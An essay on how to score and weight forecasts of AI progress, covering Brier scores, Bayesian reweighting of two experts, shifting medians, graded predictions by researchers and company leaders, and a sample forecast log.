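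In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. He gave no test for this forecast, so anyone grading it has to choose one. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions, counts it as a miss because the number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth shows hospitals still wanted radiologists, but it doesn't quite test whether deep learning did better than them.

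The usual measure for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If A gives a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2028 and B gives 10%, A scores 0.25 either way, while B scores 0.81 if it arrives by then and 0.01 if it doesn't.

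Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by reporting a probability they don't believe. Suppose the researcher thinks the chance is 30%. If she reports 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21. If she reports 10% to sound sober or 50% to sound alarmed, it worsens to 0.25 either way.

### How far one result should change her trust

If 2028 ends without the milestone, B's score will be 25 times better than A's, but B won't deserve 25 times as much trust. To update her weights, the researcher should multiply each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what actually happened, then rescale the weights to sum to 1. Here is the result if she starts from equal weights.

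| By the end of 2028 | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | A's new weight | B's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone arrives | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Milestone doesn't arrive | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Arrival would change her trust more, because A thought it five times as likely as B did. B thought non-arrival only 1.8 times as likely as A did, so two years without arrival are fairly weak evidence against A. The rule also assumes that either A or B has roughly the right picture of AI, and if both are badly wrong, it will favour whichever is less wrong.

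She has to be more careful with several results at once, because one mistake can affect them all. In the 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, domain experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to what AI went on to achieve on four tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities as 21.4% against 9.3%, 25% against 7.2%, 43.5% against 20.1% and 8.6% against 2.3%. Anyone who underestimated AI progress over those few years would have done badly on all four tests. Counted as one surprise, the results favour the experts by about 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would treat the results as independent and favour the experts by about 65 to 1, leaving the superforecasters with almost no weight.

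### Why a date can slip without anyone being wrong

The average of the two forecasts has its median at the end of 2032. If two years pass and the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the chance of arrival by the end of 2032 falls to about 29%, as the researcher told the official, and the median moves more than five years later, to the spring of 2038.

A's own median moves from the end of 2028 to the end of 2032, although A hasn't changed her mind about anything. B's moves from August 2039 to the end of 2040. The median of the average moves further than either because the average also shifts weight from A to B. (The 29% already includes that shift, so she shouldn't apply the new weights again afterwards.)

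A forecaster can expect her median to move later for as long as nothing happens, so later medians don't by themselves show that her forecasts failed. But she shouldn't expect her next probability for a fixed deadline, such as 2032, to be higher or lower on average. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that the event happens by 2028 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2032. The 50% already allows for both outcomes in 2028, since it would rise to 100% if the event had happened and fall to about 29% if it hadn't, and 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.29 is about 0.50. A median that keeps moving earlier, as Lifland's did until 2025, is therefore better evidence of a mistake than one that keeps moving later.

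### Eighteen months of progress

Forecasts of the milestone can't be scored yet, so the researcher has to judge forecasters on smaller questions. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026) compares forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself with what AI had done in the previous 18 months. Some of those forecasts are below, with the expert panel's own figures where it published them.

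| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, 2030 | Median expert: 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Median expert: 3.4 hours; superforecaster: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
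| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The forecasts for FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days, were much too low. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of the panel's experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, so about three quarters expected a lower score by 2030 than AI achieved in 2026.

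The miss on METR's time horizon is less clear. Todd writes that most people expected three hours by the end of 2026 and that AI reached that by April. The Forecasting Research Institute's page shows that three hours was the public's median, while the experts and superforecasters gave slightly higher figures that METR's May measurement didn't quite reach. Those forecasts still look too low, since more than seven months remained. But the panel made them in April and May 2026, so they don't test how well anyone can forecast 18 months ahead.

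Todd also counts a question about AI at work as an underestimate. Most panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of their work at the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But the survey had told them that the starting point was 2%, so they were predicting a doubling. Murphy and colleagues note that a later version of the source put the starting point between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Measured from 4.1%, use grew by about 40%, which is slower than the panelists expected. An out-of-date starting figure can make people look too cautious about growth when they were too optimistic.

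Todd estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*, which puts the world two to five months behind the story after 18 months. The estimate comes from the scenario's own authors, who had to choose which predictions to count. Their median forecasts were also later than the story's dates. If we assume a constant pace and take each median as the middle of its year, Kokotajlo's median of 2028 implied about 77% of the story's speed and Lifland's median of 2031 about 40%. By this measure, progress so far has been roughly what Kokotajlo expected and faster than Lifland expected. This is only a rough check, because the story speeds up sharply near the end.

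Five forecasts are too few to show whether Todd is well calibrated. The outcome fell within his range in three of his five formal forecasts, and in the other two he predicted much slower progress than occurred. If those were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time. His explanation for the misses is more useful than the count. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend held.

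### The mathematics forecast

The largest miss came from AI researchers. When AI Impacts surveyed them again in December 2024, their median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054, according to Todd. The 1,580 participants (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*) were about a tenth of those invited, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

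AI took less than two years. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem after thousands of agents had worked on it for 88 hours. The Straits Times covered the announcement and mathematicians' alarm at it in *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models on November 20.

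A forecast with a median of 2054 still leaves some chance of 2026. If the forecaster thought the chance was the same every year, they would have given about 5% by the end of 2026. That forecast would still get a poor Brier score, about 0.9, if the event happened by then.

The expert panel did better in 2025. Its median probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 was 60%, which scores 0.16. But the panelists disagreed widely. The most confident quarter gave more than 81% and score below 0.04, while the least confident quarter gave less than 30% and score above 0.49. Todd gave 7% by December 2027, which scores 0.86, but that isn't comparable with the panel's 0.16 because his deadline was much earlier.

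The error about mathematics is probably little reason to discount the rest of the AI Impacts survey, including its median of 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The respondents dated that 12 years before the mathematics result. One person could believe both, if a famous problem might defeat even machines that outdo mathematicians, but the respondents probably weren't deriving both dates from one view of progress. The survey's date for automating every occupation was 2098, so the gap between the two wordings had narrowed since 2023 but was still 56 years.

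### Company leaders and their missed dates

Todd found that the people who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and that they were only slightly so. He suggests that readers who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well.

AI company leaders look worse in AI Forecast Ledger. By September 2026, its graders had settled five of the 11 predictions they track, and four were wrong. One of the four was Geoffrey Hinton's, and the other three came from company leaders. Dario Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The one correct prediction, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't run an AI company.

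Both accounts can be right, because the Ledger's graders ask whether something happened by its deadline and Todd asks how late it was. But Todd's correction multiplies the wait by up to three, so it adds more years to longer forecasts. When Murphy and colleagues published in November 2025, company leaders were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, or one to four years away. Tripling the longest wait would move the latest date to 2037. Nobody knows whether the same factor would apply, but the fact that past forecasts were a year late is no reason to expect these to be only a year late.

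Five results are too few to rank anyone. The Ledger also tracks only the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and uses AI models to check its verdicts.

An analysis of 95 past predictions, which RAND's reviewers cite, found that many forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because someone who sees a steady 3.4% chance of AGI each year will have a median 20 years ahead every year until it arrives. AI researchers' recent forecasts don't fit the pattern. According to Portfolio, their median for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 years away at the end of 2024.

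### How the choice of questions affects the verdict

How accurate forecasters seem depends a good deal on the questions they are asked. A 2023 analysis of forecasts on the Metaculus website, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, published research and, less clearly, economic measures. More recently, forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. The same group overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the figure was about 0.6%.

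An older survey can look more or less accurate depending on which milestones are scored. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judged the experts' pace "just right" overall. By then, AI could write school essays but couldn't fold laundry. A forecaster can be right on average while expecting progress too late in language and too early in robotics, and that average won't help an official whose decision depends on only one of them.

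Grading questions as soon as events settle them can also bias the scores. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* quotes the panel's question about Millennium Prize Problems, which had deadlines of 2027, 2030 and 2040. AI met all three deadlines by succeeding in 2026. If it had failed so far, the question would still be open for all three. Any question about 2040 that events have already settled is therefore one where progress was fast, so grading only those questions favours the forecasters who expected the fastest progress. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the questions in advance and including some whose deadlines have passed without the event.

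### From next year's benchmarks to AGI

A good record of forecasting benchmarks may not show whom to trust about AGI. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters were mostly early in their careers and expected AGI soon, with about half expecting machines to be able to do every task better than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on several benchmarks. For example, they predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were further off on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they predicted 62% and AI reached 82%.

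This gives little support to short timelines, because forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Some people expect AGI late because they think benchmarks measure little of what matters, not because they expect low scores. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as examples of forecasters who differ in this way. If two forecasters predict the same benchmark score and are right, the result gives the researcher no reason to change the weight given to either.

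Staff of the AI Futures Project did well in the same survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th out of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Each did worst on a benchmark where he overestimated progress. These results support the group's judgment about the next year more than its account of what happens once AI automates research.

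The 2022 tournament gives similar grounds for caution, because forecasters' accuracy on the questions settled so far had almost no correlation with how much risk they saw by 2100. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is an impressive advantage, but 300 days is less than a tenth of the time to 2040.

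She could also ask an AI for a forecast. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that the best language models had better Brier scores than the crowd on 464 questions, but much worse scores than a group of experts. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, nobody yet knows how far this skill extends to less traditional questions. About a year ago AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as "when will AGI arrive if nobody slows development?" An AI's forecast may deserve consideration alongside A's and B's, but AI forecasters have no track record on AGI either.

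### Whether anyone has earned more than equal weight

For questions about AI over the next year or two, domain experts and forecasters who follow AI closely have earned more weight than superforecasters who don't, and all of them have earned more than the public. The case for giving experts more weight is specific to AI. Across all the settled questions in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and on average neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so their errors about AI don't show that they are cautious about technology in general.

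For AGI, a record on short-range questions justifies only a modest adjustment. Suppose A's forecasts on such questions favour her over B by 4 to 1, and the researcher thinks these questions are about half as informative about AGI. A rule of thumb is to take the square root of the ratio, which gives 2 to 1 and raises A's share of the weight from half to two thirds. Doubling A's relative weight in this way raises the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 only from 30% to 37%, and moves the median a year and a half earlier, from the end of 2032 to the middle of 2031.

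Experts did better than superforecasters on AI in 2022, but trusting them more would make the forecast slightly later, not earlier as one might expect. In 2026 the panel's experts put AGI in 2050, and its superforecasters put it in 2047.

### A routine for revising

The researcher should keep a dated log with an entry for each forecast and each change. Each entry should state the exact milestone, the deadline, the probability, her weights for A and B, her main reasons and any assumption about slowdowns. When she changes a number, she should record whether the cause was new data, a change of judgment, a colleague's opinion or a deadline that passed. Otherwise she won't be able to tell later which of these improved her forecasts.

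She should also write down in advance what would change her mind. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers most often named coding ability. One wanted to see 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, and others asked when AI would complete tasks that take people 40 hours. Another would look for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive.

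An impressive result may tell forecasters little if they already expected it. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters which test results would change their forecasts of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median forecast would rise to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%. If AI beat people at day-long research tasks, their forecasts would hardly change, because many of the forecasters already expected that by 2027.

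Suppose AI has a 60% chance of passing the month-long test by the end of 2027 if the milestone will arrive by the end of 2028, and a 20% chance if it won't. Passing would raise the researcher's forecast from 30% to 56%, and failing would lower it to 18%. If the chances of passing an easier test were 98% and 90%, passing it would raise her forecast only to 32%. She should work out the figures for both outcomes before the test, because afterward she may be tempted to treat a pass as important and a failure as only a delay.

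Here is how her entry might look.

> As of 5 December 2026, I think there is a 30% chance that AI, including unreleased AI, will match top human experts at nearly all mental work by the end of 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. This is the average of Expert A's 50% and Expert B's 10%, which I weight equally because I can't find a mistake in either. I will move to 56% if AI beats human researchers at open-ended month-long projects by the end of 2027, and to 18% if it doesn't. A colleague who has published no timeline will decide whether it has. I will next review this forecast on 1 March 2027.

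The figures assume she learns nothing else important in the meantime. If she does, she can depart from them, but she should record why.

When she changes the weights, she should keep scoring the old equal-weight average alongside the new one. The old average will be hard to beat. In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If her new weights haven't produced better scores after a few dozen questions, she should go back to equal ones.
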